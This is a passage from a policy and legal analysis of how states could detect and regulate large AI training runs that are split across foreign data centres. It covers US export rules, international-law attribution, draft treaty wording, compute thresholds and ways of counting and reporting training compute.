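BIS may ask licence applicants what a customer plans to train and could make its approval depend on the answer. But the rule contains no general duty to report a training run and sets no threshold in FLOP. It does not require the operator to measure utilisation or the developer to keep a total of the compute it uses. The monthly reports would show that someone sent 20,000 H100s to Malaysia, but not whether the chips had been used to train a model.

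The remote-access rule also gives BIS information about only some developers. If A in the worked example is France, the developer can perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in B and C without BIS learning of the run through the rule. If A is China, the developer needs a licence even to run a chatbot on a fiftieth of the chips. This makes sense for a government worried about China's military and intelligence services, but is of little help to one that wants to know about dangerous models regardless of who trains them.

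### Responses and pressure on host states

Malaysia told its operators to comply with the rule. Its plan to count imported GPUs could help Malaysian buyers obtain licences, since BIS considers the strength of the host country's controls. But Malaysia would be helping to enforce US policy with no say in which customers that policy excludes.

For Chinese developers, the effect depends on how many licences BIS grants. If it grants few, companies that rely on overseas capacity, as Moonshot reportedly does, could take much longer to release new models. The Commerce Department's failure to act on ByteDance's and Alibaba's H200 applications is a discouraging precedent, although BIS could treat rentals differently from chips for the companies' own data centres.

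Law firms' first advice to the industry has focused on cost and uncertainty. Holland & Knight see a significant new burden throughout the supply chain, and Morrison Foerster encourage companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring for data centres in allied countries, because the rule does not ban American chips there. Law firms have an interest in selling compliance advice, but the terms they identify are in fact undefined, and an operator has to decide how to handle them before February.

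BIS can enforce the rule abroad by blocking further chip deliveries to an operator that breaks it. Foreign AI projects rely so heavily on American-designed GPUs that few operators could easily ignore that threat. The threat is weaker against a data centre that already has all the chips it needs for the next few years.

BIS has therefore threatened host states as well as companies. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export-control system. A government could thus lose access to chips for failing to stop a private data centre from serving a Chinese customer, even if it has broken no agreement with the United States.

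## State responsibility under an international agreement

The United States can pressure a host state by withholding chips, but this does not make the host legally responsible for what a foreign customer trains there. An international agreement could, if states promised each other to prevent or report certain training runs. A state that broke its promise would then be legally responsible to the others. When a developer rents servers abroad, it may be hard to tell which state has broken its promise.

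No international agreement to limit AI training exists, but researchers have proposed several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full treaty text, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance reports and approval for those above 10^22 FLOP. The run in the worked example would pass the 10^22 threshold in under 11 minutes and the 10^24 limit in under 18 hours, and would finish at about 160 times that limit.

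*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international body that would certify whether each state regulates AI adequately.

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that counts as its own and violates one of its obligations. A private company's training run rarely counts as state conduct. Treaties therefore often require states to control what private parties do, so that a state can be in breach for failing to act.

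### When a company's act counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the rules on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A company's conduct is not attributed to a state merely because the company has its headquarters there. Two exceptions matter for a training run.

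Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. If B's law let the operator approve or refuse large training runs on the government's behalf, and the operator approved a forbidden run, its approval could count as B's act. Renting out chips is ordinary business, even if the operator needs a licence for it. A duty to keep records or report customers would probably not change that, because a company does not exercise the state's powers simply by obeying the law.

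Article 8 covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that this did not make it responsible for their violations of humanitarian law. Responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The court confirmed this standard in 2007 and rejected the looser "overall control" test that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used.

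The test concerns a state's control over a company's particular act, not a company's control over a server. If A gives the developer cheap electricity and buys 30% of its shares, the training run is still the developer's act. If A's defence ministry orders the model, sets the schedule and can cancel the run, A is probably responsible for it. Even full state ownership is not enough without evidence that A used its ownership to bring about the run.

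Other governments would have trouble finding such evidence. They might detect 40,000 busy chips in B and C, but not a conversation between a minister and the developer's chief executive. If a treaty only forbade states to carry out large training runs themselves, a government could leave the work to a private company and deny any involvement.

### The duty of due diligence

International law also requires states to take reasonable care over what happens on their territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines. It concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

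The court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the waters. But it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, since a state cannot easily investigate on another's territory. Customs records and a large grid connection could similarly suggest that B knew about a cluster of 20,000 H100s, but they would not show that B knew what the chips were computing.

If responsibility depended only on actual knowledge, a host would have a reason not to ask its data centres any questions. Later case law weakens that incentive. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice described due diligence as including vigilance in enforcing rules and supervising private operators. A host that has suitable rules but never checks whether companies follow them may therefore fail to exercise due diligence.

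It is doubtful that this general duty covers a training run. A draft article by the International Law Commission covers activities that involve a risk of harm and are "in the territory or otherwise under the jurisdiction or control" of a state. A chemical spill causes harm directly, but harm from a training run would come later, from what people did with the model or what the model did, and governments disagree about how likely this is. Without a treaty, B could plausibly argue that it had no duty to stop the run or tell anyone about it.

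A treaty could forbid the training run itself, so that nobody would have to prove harm. Its drafters would have to decide how strict a host state's duty should be. Under a duty of due diligence, a host state would not be in breach if it made reasonable checks and the developer deceived it. A duty to guarantee that no forbidden run takes place would be simpler to apply, but small host states might refuse to accept responsibility for runs they had little chance of detecting.

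### What the weapons treaties cover

Weapons treaties offer three models for deciding which private activities a state has to answer for.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA document *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* applies safeguards to a state's civilian nuclear work "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

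The first part of this formula depends on where an activity takes place. The last part adds activities that the state controls abroad, such as a laboratory that its government operates in another country. The developer's training run in B would be under A's control only if A's government controlled it. The run might still be under A's jurisdiction, since a state may regulate its own companies abroad, but the formula does not specify whether jurisdiction extends that far.

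Before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, the IAEA applied safeguards mainly to specific facilities. It then moved to a system that covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. An AI agreement that applied only to a list of known data centres would resemble the older system, and a developer could avoid it by using an unlisted site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the state's duties more precisely. Each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states. It must not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to "natural persons" of its nationality wherever they are.

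A natural person is a human being, so the last duty does not cover companies. If the same wording applied to training, A would have to make it a crime for an engineer with A's nationality to train a forbidden model in B, but that clause would not require A to punish her employer. The duty over A's territory would help if the developer's staff launched the run from an office in A, but less if the company had moved the whole team to B.

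The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, requires each member to prohibit and prevent nuclear explosions at any place under its "jurisdiction or control". Tying the ban to a place works well for an explosion, which happens in one location, but a training run can use machines in two countries and engineers in a third. A separate article on national laws extends these duties to members' nationals abroad, but only to natural persons.

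### What "any entity within its jurisdiction" means

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids each party to conduct training runs above the limit or to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct them. The same phrase determines which runs a party must report. Article II defines 20 terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but not "jurisdiction". The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for such a treaty, does not define the word either.

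In Article IV, the phrase describes the entity, not the place as it does in the test-ban treaty. The developer has its headquarters in A, so it is within A's jurisdiction even on a narrow, territorial reading. If A lets the developer carry out the run, A is in breach, even though all the servers are in B and C.

It is less clear whether B and C are also in breach. The developer has no office in either country and only sends jobs over a network. It arguably comes within their jurisdiction by using machines on their territory. But B could reply that the only company within its jurisdiction is the operator, which supplied the chips but did not conduct the run.

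The developer could exploit the same uncertainty by setting up a subsidiary in B to do the training. The subsidiary would clearly be within B's jurisdiction. A would still have authority over the parent company, but it would have a better argument that it had not permitted any entity *within its jurisdiction* to conduct the run.

Other articles partly make up for this. Article I requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article II presumes that any development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. Together, they give the other parties a good argument that B must stop the run, whoever the customer is.

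Article V also clearly covers the hosts' chips. Each party must ensure that all sizeable clusters in its jurisdiction are in declared facilities and monitored. Foreign companies can keep their chips there. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because cloud customers already work this way.

Each party must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available. The draft does not require the register to name the owner, operator or customer. Under Article VII, inspectors can get more information, for example by having the operator declare its workloads and rerunning some of them to check the declarations.

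The article on research deals with cross-border work much more clearly. Parties may not assist prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing controlled chips. The commentary explains that this covers a company in one jurisdiction with an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. But the ban covers research on subjects such as better training methods and chip designs, so a very large run that used only familiar methods might not fall under it. Article IV has no equivalent ban on assisting someone else's training run.

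The uncertainty also affects permitted runs. A developer that used 1,000 H100s for 20 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 6.8 × 10^23 operations, which is below the threshold for the ban but far above the reporting limit. A would have to report the run before it began. B might have to report it too, or might assume that A had done so. If neither reported it, A would clearly be in breach, but whether B was too would depend on the undefined word.

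### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether a state had adopted agreed standards for companies and could enforce them. The proposal follows bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how states supervise aviation. If a country's supervision falls short, the United States can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

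Under one version of the standards, a certified state would issue three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a licence for each model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP. It would have to tell the regulator in advance what hardware it planned to use.
- An AI company that used more than a certain amount of compute would need a licence for itself, which would depend on its security and past compliance.
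- Data centres and their operators would need a licence above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips. They could not supply computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

This combines the developer test with duties on operators, so one company's mistake or lie need not hide the whole run. The licences still leave some cross-border questions open. If the operator from D runs a site in B, either country could license it, and the two would have to agree on who checks its customers.

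Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those jurisdictions. A state might have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified itself. Trager and colleagues argue that this makes enforcement the default, whereas most treaties rely on a few states to find the political will to punish a violation. They also warn that the arrangement could unravel if an important market left.

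Another weakness is that trade rules work best when a developer wants to sell something. A company that trained a model in an uncertified country and used it only internally would lose little from an import ban. The origin of software is also harder to trace than that of a shipment of timber. The proposal leaves out AI that governments build directly for military or intelligence purposes, so a defence ministry's training run would need a separate agreement.

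### Hosts outside the agreement

Suppose A has joined the agreement but B and C have not. A treaty does not bind states that have not accepted it, so B and C would not be in breach if they let the run go ahead. Whether A would be in breach depends on its duties under the agreement.

The test-ban treaty's main prohibition would probably not cover the training run, because the servers are not at a place under A's jurisdiction or control. The nuclear formula would cover the run if A controlled the run or if jurisdiction included A's companies abroad. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, A would be in breach if it permitted the run, because the developer is within A's jurisdiction.

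The draft would also make it very difficult to carry out a smaller run lawfully in B. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training facility. If B refused to let them in, they could not approve the run, and A would have to stop its developer from training there.

The coalition would try to keep AI chips out of B. The draft sets a presumption that parties will refuse to sell or transfer them to states outside the agreement. But B might already have chips, make its own or buy smuggled ones. It is also unclear whether A would have to declare a cluster that a company from A owned in B, because Article V covers only chips within A's jurisdiction.

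Under the certification proposal, A could refuse the developer a licence to train in an uncertified country. The finished model would also be shut out of certified markets because its supply chain would include an uncertified jurisdiction. B would not be legally responsible, but could lose customers and access to chips.

If such pressure fails, Article XII of the draft lets parties impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force to disable the hardware. Parties would agree not to treat properly limited action as aggression, but B would not have agreed to this, and the United Nations Charter generally prohibits force against another state. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence, but many governments would reject the claim that a training run justifies force when no attack has occurred or is imminent. Denying B chips has a much stronger legal basis.

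### Customers from outside the agreement

In the reverse case, B and C have joined but A has not. A has no duty to stop its developer, so the agreement has to rely on the hosts to stop the run. If the three weapons treaties applied to training, all of them would cover the run because the servers are on the hosts' territory.

The commentary on the draft says that states outside the agreement could still use chips in member states remotely, with monitoring to ensure that nobody used them to break the training limits. This shows that Scher and colleagues want Article IV to cover foreign customers, but the article does not say so clearly. It would be safer to require each party to prevent any training run on its territory that exceeds the limit, "whoever conducts it".

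The paper also considers banning coalition members from renting chips to developers from non-member states. This would give states another reason to join, since they could not use the coalition's computing power without accepting its rules. However, a developer from a non-member state that rents chips in a member state has to give inspectors its code and data before a large run, which it would not have to do at home. A ban might push such developers towards hosts that nobody monitors.

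Trager and colleagues would stop the training run by barring the operator from serving an unlicensed developer. B would then have to either find a way to license companies from uncertified states or turn them away.

| Wording | Hosts outside, developer from a member state | Hosts inside, developer from a non-member state |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty's main prohibition: places under "jurisdiction or control" | Probably no state is responsible | Hosts |
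| Nuclear safeguards: territory, jurisdiction or control anywhere | Developer's home state, if it controls the run or "jurisdiction" includes companies abroad | Hosts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: territory, places under control, individual nationals | Developer's home state, for acts on its territory and by its individual nationals | Hosts |
| Scher and colleagues' Article IV: "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Developer's home state | Hosts, if a foreign customer counts |
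| Trager and colleagues' licences | Developer's home state, by licensing the developer | Hosts, by licensing the operator |

Another gap arises if only D, the operator's home state, has joined. The operator supplies 40,000 chips for the run but probably does not "conduct" it, so Article IV would not clearly make D responsible. A ban on assistance, like the one in the draft's article on research, would close this gap if it also covered training.

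A treaty that closed all three gaps would require each party to prevent forbidden runs on its territory, whoever the customer is. Each party would also have to stop its own companies, and foreign companies they control, from conducting such runs anywhere or supplying computing power for them. The main objection is that a small state may know little about what its companies do abroad. A duty of due diligence would allow for this, but the state would still have to ask its companies about this work and punish those that lied.

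### Whose inspectors need access

Inspectors may need evidence from states other than the one that is legally responsible. Only the hosts can let inspectors into the data centres. The operator's billing records may be in D, while the developer's code and plans are likely to be in A.

If only A is a member, its officials can search the developer's office and question its staff. The draft also protects employees who report violations, and cancels contract terms that would stop them from doing so. A could find out what the developer intended to train, but would need B's consent to confirm what the machines in B were doing.

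Scher and colleagues think satellite images can reveal data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, so both sites in the example should be visible. But the images would not show what the chips were computing or who had rented them.

A host can also accept inspections without joining the agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows IAEA inspections under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan under their proposed agreement. Such an arrangement could also work for other hosts, particularly those that depend on the coalition for chips.

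If B and C are members, inspectors would already monitor their declared clusters. The draft also provides for short-notice challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites. The United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could protect an ally. The state where the site is located then has 24 hours to open it. Officials may check people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but this would not stop anyone from copying a model out over the network.

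During even a one-day delay, the 40,000 H100s could perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft allows for an entire training run. The agreement should therefore require the host to have the operator suspend the suspected job as soon as the inspection is approved. The model's saved state would also have to be preserved as evidence.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, a member can request an inspection on another member's territory or "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. An AI agreement could use the same wording to cover government data centres abroad. This wording would still not let state A invite inspectors into a private building in state B without B's permission.

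Trager and colleagues would leave most inspections to each state's own regulator and have the international body audit the regulator. This gives foreign officials less chance to learn a company's secrets. A state without enough experts could ask the body to monitor companies for it. But other states would have to trust a regulator that may want to protect a national champion. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would not trust each other that much, so they would let each country verify compliance independently.

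### Starting with advance notice

Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that there was not yet enough political will for their agreement. They describe a possible path towards it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin to share information about AI developments. At the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels, notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential information each year about important AI systems, including the hardware they use and the location of data centres.

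Even this modest step would need a rule for rented servers. If each government reported only runs on its own territory, neither would report a Chinese company's run in Johor. If each also reported its own companies' runs abroad, China would have to report it. The United States might have to as well, if an American company operated the servers and the agreement covered operators. Malaysia would have no duty under a bilateral agreement, although it is the only one of the three that could send inspectors to the site without another government's permission.

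## Counting compute across sites, countries and companies

Governments that promise to notify each other of large training runs have to agree how to add up the compute. The same run can be above or below a threshold depending on whether they count compute by building, customer account, set of connected machines or model. They must also decide whether to measure the chips a developer has or the operations those chips perform.

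### Capacity and use

A capacity threshold applies to the chips that a company can use at one time. The American rule on remote access sets one at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A use threshold applies to the total operations the chips perform over a whole training run. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law sets one at 10^26.

A regulator can check computing capacity against an inventory or a rental contract before training starts, but the same capacity could be used to train a model or to run a chatbot for many users. The amount of compute used in training is more closely related to what the finished model can do, but someone has to estimate it in advance or measure it during the run.

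To convert capacity into use, divide the use threshold by the speed at which the chips actually work. For 758 H100s, the number that just exceeds the American threshold, the calculation at 40% utilisation is:

- Speed: 758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- Time to 10^25 FLOP: 10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 1.1 years
- Time to 10^26 FLOP: ten times as long, or about 10.6 years

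Other capacity thresholds give very different results at the same utilisation:

| Capacity threshold | H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters | 16 | 50 years | 501 years |
| American rule on remote access | 758 | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
| Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 | About 101,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

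Performing 10^26 operations in 120 days would require about 24,400 H100s, or 32 times the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. A regulator looking for such runs among all customers above the threshold would therefore have to sort through many who could not finish one in a reasonable time.

The conversion also depends on the number format. TPP adjusts for the length of the numbers, so a chip that is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats. In its July 2025 guidelines, however, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever the format. If the developer used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the 758 chips would by this count reach 10^25 FLOP in about six months. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

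Even a chip's speed needs an official figure. The count of 758 chips is based on 15,832 TPP per H100. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses 15,824, which would put 758 chips just below the American threshold.

The same draft supports its limits on use by requiring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. A developer hiding from inspectors would therefore have very few chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to reach the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach its reporting threshold of 10^22. This capacity limit thus makes the ban much harder to evade than the reporting duty.

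### Four ways to count one run

Suppose a law requires a report on any training run above 10^26 operations. The developer in the worked example divides its run evenly between B and C, so the compute at each site is:

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 10,368,000 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Each half of the run is below the reporting threshold, but the whole run, at about 1.6 × 10^26, is well above it. Whether anyone has to report therefore depends on which compute the law counts together.

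| Unit of counting | Result for the example | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 8.2 × 10^25 in B and the same in C | Operator |
| Customer | 1.6 × 10^26 on the reseller's account | Operator for usage, reseller for the developer's name |
| Linked cluster | 1.6 × 10^26 if the two sites count as linked | Operator, or each operator for its own part |
| Model | 1.6 × 10^26 plus other work on the same model | Developer |

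Counting by site is easiest for a host state, which can send an inspector to an address. This method misses the example run and can also produce false alarms. For example, a site with 20,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs 10^26 operations every 146 days, even if it serves a hundred small customers.

An operator that counts each customer separately can avoid those false alarms and combine a customer's work in B and C. But a customer that trains four unrelated models with 4 × 10^25 operations each would appear to have crossed the threshold, and a developer that rents through two subsidiaries could appear to have stayed below it.

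Counting by linked cluster adds up the compute of connected machines, regardless of whose name is on the account. The American rule on remote access already counts capacity this way. Links are only a starting point for counting the compute used, because a cloud company may connect all its sites and run thousands of unrelated jobs on them. The operator therefore has to show which machines were working on the same job.

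A count by model comes closest to what legislators care about. It stays the same if the developer changes operator halfway through training or returns to the model a year later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. It also warns that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one.

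The developer has most of the data for this count. Erben and colleagues think compute providers might be able to verify usage without seeing the developer's proprietary information, though each could do so only for its own machines.

### When separate machines form one cluster

The draft treaty contains an unusually precise definition of a cluster. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

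- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between their separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total on 16 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would be enough. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same three conditions but no memory limit.

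Scher and colleagues chose the figures of 16 H100s and 25 Gbit/s partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 Gbit/s.

In the example, the chips in B form one cluster because they are in the same place, and the chips in C form another for the same reason. All 40,000 chips also form a single cluster because they train one model together. The developer could not change this by using a slow connection between B and C, since the third condition has no minimum bandwidth.

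The first condition can also group unrelated chips together. If two companies each keep ten H100s in the same colocation building, the chips form a covered cluster of 20 under a literal reading. This suits a treaty meant to bring chips under monitoring, but a law on reporting training runs would need to separate the two companies' work.

The memory limit matters for older chips, which tend to have more memory for their speed. The European Commission's guidelines use a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second for an A100 with 40 GB of memory. A limit on speed alone would let someone keep 52 of these chips outside the monitored facilities, and the memory limit reduces that to 32.

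### Training across distant sites

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to hinder illicit distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on the same model. Each group has to hold all or part of the model in memory and exchange training updates with the other groups.

The second requirement makes distance a problem. Suppose the model in the example has one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each stored in 16 bits. A full copy is 16 trillion bits, which takes nearly 11 minutes to send at 25 Gbit/s. If B and C had to exchange a full copy after every small step of training, the chips would be idle most of the time.

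The developer can pay for a much faster connection, or let each site train on its own for longer before combining the results. With one exchange every 12 hours, sending a copy of the model at 25 Gbit/s would take only about 1.5% of the time. But the two copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same number of operations, and a FLOP count doesn't capture that loss.

The run would finish below the legal threshold of 10^26 only if the split reduced its speed by about 39%. If waiting reduced utilisation from 40% to 30%, the total would still be about 1.2 × 10^26, and the run would cross the threshold on day 98 instead of day 74.

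For a rule that counts by site, the height of the threshold largely determines how much effort evasion takes:

| Threshold per site | Sites needed to keep each equal share of the example run below it |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 17 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 165 |

A developer needs only two large sites to evade a threshold of 10^26, not hundreds of small data centres. At a threshold of 10^25, it would need 17 sites with about 2,400 H100s each. More sites mean more contracts, more connections and more people who might report the run.

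Avoiding the draft treaty's monitoring would take far more sites, because the example's chips would have to be split into 2,500 separate groups of 16. Under the treaty's definition, those groups would still form one cluster as soon as they worked together, so the developer would be breaking the rule. A smaller violation would be easier to organise, since 16 such groups could perform 10^24 operations in 120 days. Inspectors might not find the groups, even though the definition covers them.

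### Adding up a model's compute under EU guidelines

The EU counts compute by model, so the location of each site makes no difference to the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. A provider that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP the following year would then cross the threshold of 10^25.

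Training compute has two definitions. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, a provider counts cumulative compute, which includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the cumulative total | Need not count |
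|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Model evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the provider merges or reuses | Training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour a smaller one learns to copy |
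| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If the developer in the example uses 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 0.2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, its total including the main run is about 1.76 × 10^26. If it also used 1.5 × 10^25 on failed experiments, it could leave those out. It would report 1.8 × 10^26 to the Commission, which asks for two significant figures and a description of the method.

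The synthetic data may come from a data centre in yet another country. The operator's records for B and C would then show less compute than the developer's report, even though the records and the report were both accurate.

The exception for parent models could leave a large amount of training compute uncounted. A developer could train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it for internal use and teach a smaller model to copy it with another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the smaller model below 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to add the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but would have to add the compute used to train the parent only if it reused the parent's weights.

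Providers can estimate compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method is the multiplication of chips, speed, utilisation and time used throughout the example. The other method counts operations in the model itself, which for many large language models comes to roughly:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. A model with one trillion parameters would need about 27 trillion tokens to reach 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

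Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared figure. If the developer falsely claimed 24% utilisation to get below 10^26, it would also have to claim that it had trained on only about 16 trillion tokens, or that the model was smaller. An auditor with access to the training logs could check either claim.

The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. This makes little difference to the example run, which is far above the 10^25 threshold. But a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before pre-training starts and, if it is below the threshold, keep monitoring it.

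A different company that modifies the model counts only the compute it uses itself, and it becomes a provider if that exceeds one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Including the synthetic data and fine-tuning in the original total raises the threshold in the example from 5.5 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

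When a customer pays to fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service without receiving the weights, it can be unclear which of them is modifying the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and thinks control over the weights may be an important factor. The compute used for the fine-tuning is added to the existing total if the original provider is responsible, whereas a new count starts if the customer is.

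The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run to include large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. It separately bans training above 10^23 FLOP after a model's pre-training. Neither the definitions nor the article on training limits makes clear whether the compute from several post-training runs is counted together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be below the limit but would total 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

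### Two reports of one run

Requiring reports from both the operator and the developer makes it harder for either to hide a run, but it can also lead a regulator to count the same run twice. If both report 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, adding the reports gives 3.3 × 10^26. An international body that received figures from A for the developer, from D for the operator and from B and C for the sites could count the run three times and arrive at 4.9 × 10^26.

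The regulator cannot reliably identify duplicate reports by looking for matching figures. The operator might report 4.1 × 10^26 operations, which is what its chips could have done at peak speed, while the developer reports 1.8 × 10^26, a total that includes synthetic data. The dates may differ too, since a rental can begin before training does. Conversely, two developers could rent similar clusters in the same months and submit nearly identical figures for different models.

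A shared run identifier would solve most of this. The developer would obtain a new identifier for each run it registered, and the reseller would pass it on to the operator, as with a customer identifier. The run identifier would therefore distinguish two runs by the same customer and link the parts of a single run spread across several operators.

For the example, the regulator would receive:

| Report with the same identifier | Chip-hours | Compute |
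|---|---|---|
| Operator, site in B | 57.6 million | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Operator, site in C | 57.6 million | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Developer, main run | 115.2 million | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer, synthetic data and fine-tuning | Listed separately | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The regulator would add the operator's two reports and compare the total with the developer's figure for the main run, rather than adding all three figures. It could then ask which operator supplied the computing power for the remaining 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer claimed only 9.8 × 10^25 for the main run, the operator's measurements would be about 67% higher, which is more than the EU's 30% margin could explain.

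This works only if the developer registers the run. To find developers that don't, the law could require operators to report any large block of chip-hours without an identifier. The reporting threshold would have to be well below 10^26 operations, or each operator in a split run could again fall under it.

A dishonest developer might also register the halves in B and C as two separate runs. Developers should therefore have to state which model a run belongs to and list every site, so that a false answer is itself a violation. If another company later modifies the model, its registration could cite the original identifier, and the regulator could apply the one-third rule even if the new company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model.

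B and C would each need to send their reports to a common register, or at least exchange identifiers and totals. They could do this without naming the developer, but each would learn that the other was hosting part of the same run.

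## One training run under every test, and ways to divide the duties

A common register can add up reports of a training run only if some law obliges a company to send them. Some government must also be able to act on what they show. The table applies the four tests to the worked example and assumes that the first three belong to laws that require a report above 10^26 operations. The last column follows the American rule on remote access, which requires a licence instead of a report, and assumes that A is China.

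| | Location test | Operator test | Developer test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that may act | B and C, each for its own site | D | A, and states where the developer works or sells the model | United States |
| Company with the duty | Whoever runs the site or servers in each country | Operator | Developer | Operator, and the supplier of any new chips |
| What that company knows | Chips, power and hours of use at one site | Use of both sites, and the reseller's name | The whole run, its data and its purpose | Chips rented and, if its checks work, the customer's ultimate parent |
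| Who can enforce | Inspectors and police in B and C | D, through the operator's management | A, through the developer's staff and money | United States, mainly by withholding chips |
| What the test misses | The total for both sites | The developer behind the reseller | False figures, unless someone outside checks them | Training compute, and all developers from unrestricted countries |

If all four tests applied at once, D would receive a report of 1.6 × 10^26 operations under the reseller's name, and A would receive one from the developer. B and C would receive nothing because each half of the run is below the threshold, even though only their officials could enter the buildings and disconnect the machines.

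### Changing one fact at a time

A company that dislikes the answer a test gives can try to change the fact on which the test depends.

| Changed fact | Location | Operator | Developer | Headquarters | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's parent company moves its headquarters out of A | Same | Same | Changes if the duty depends on nationality | Changes | Moderate |
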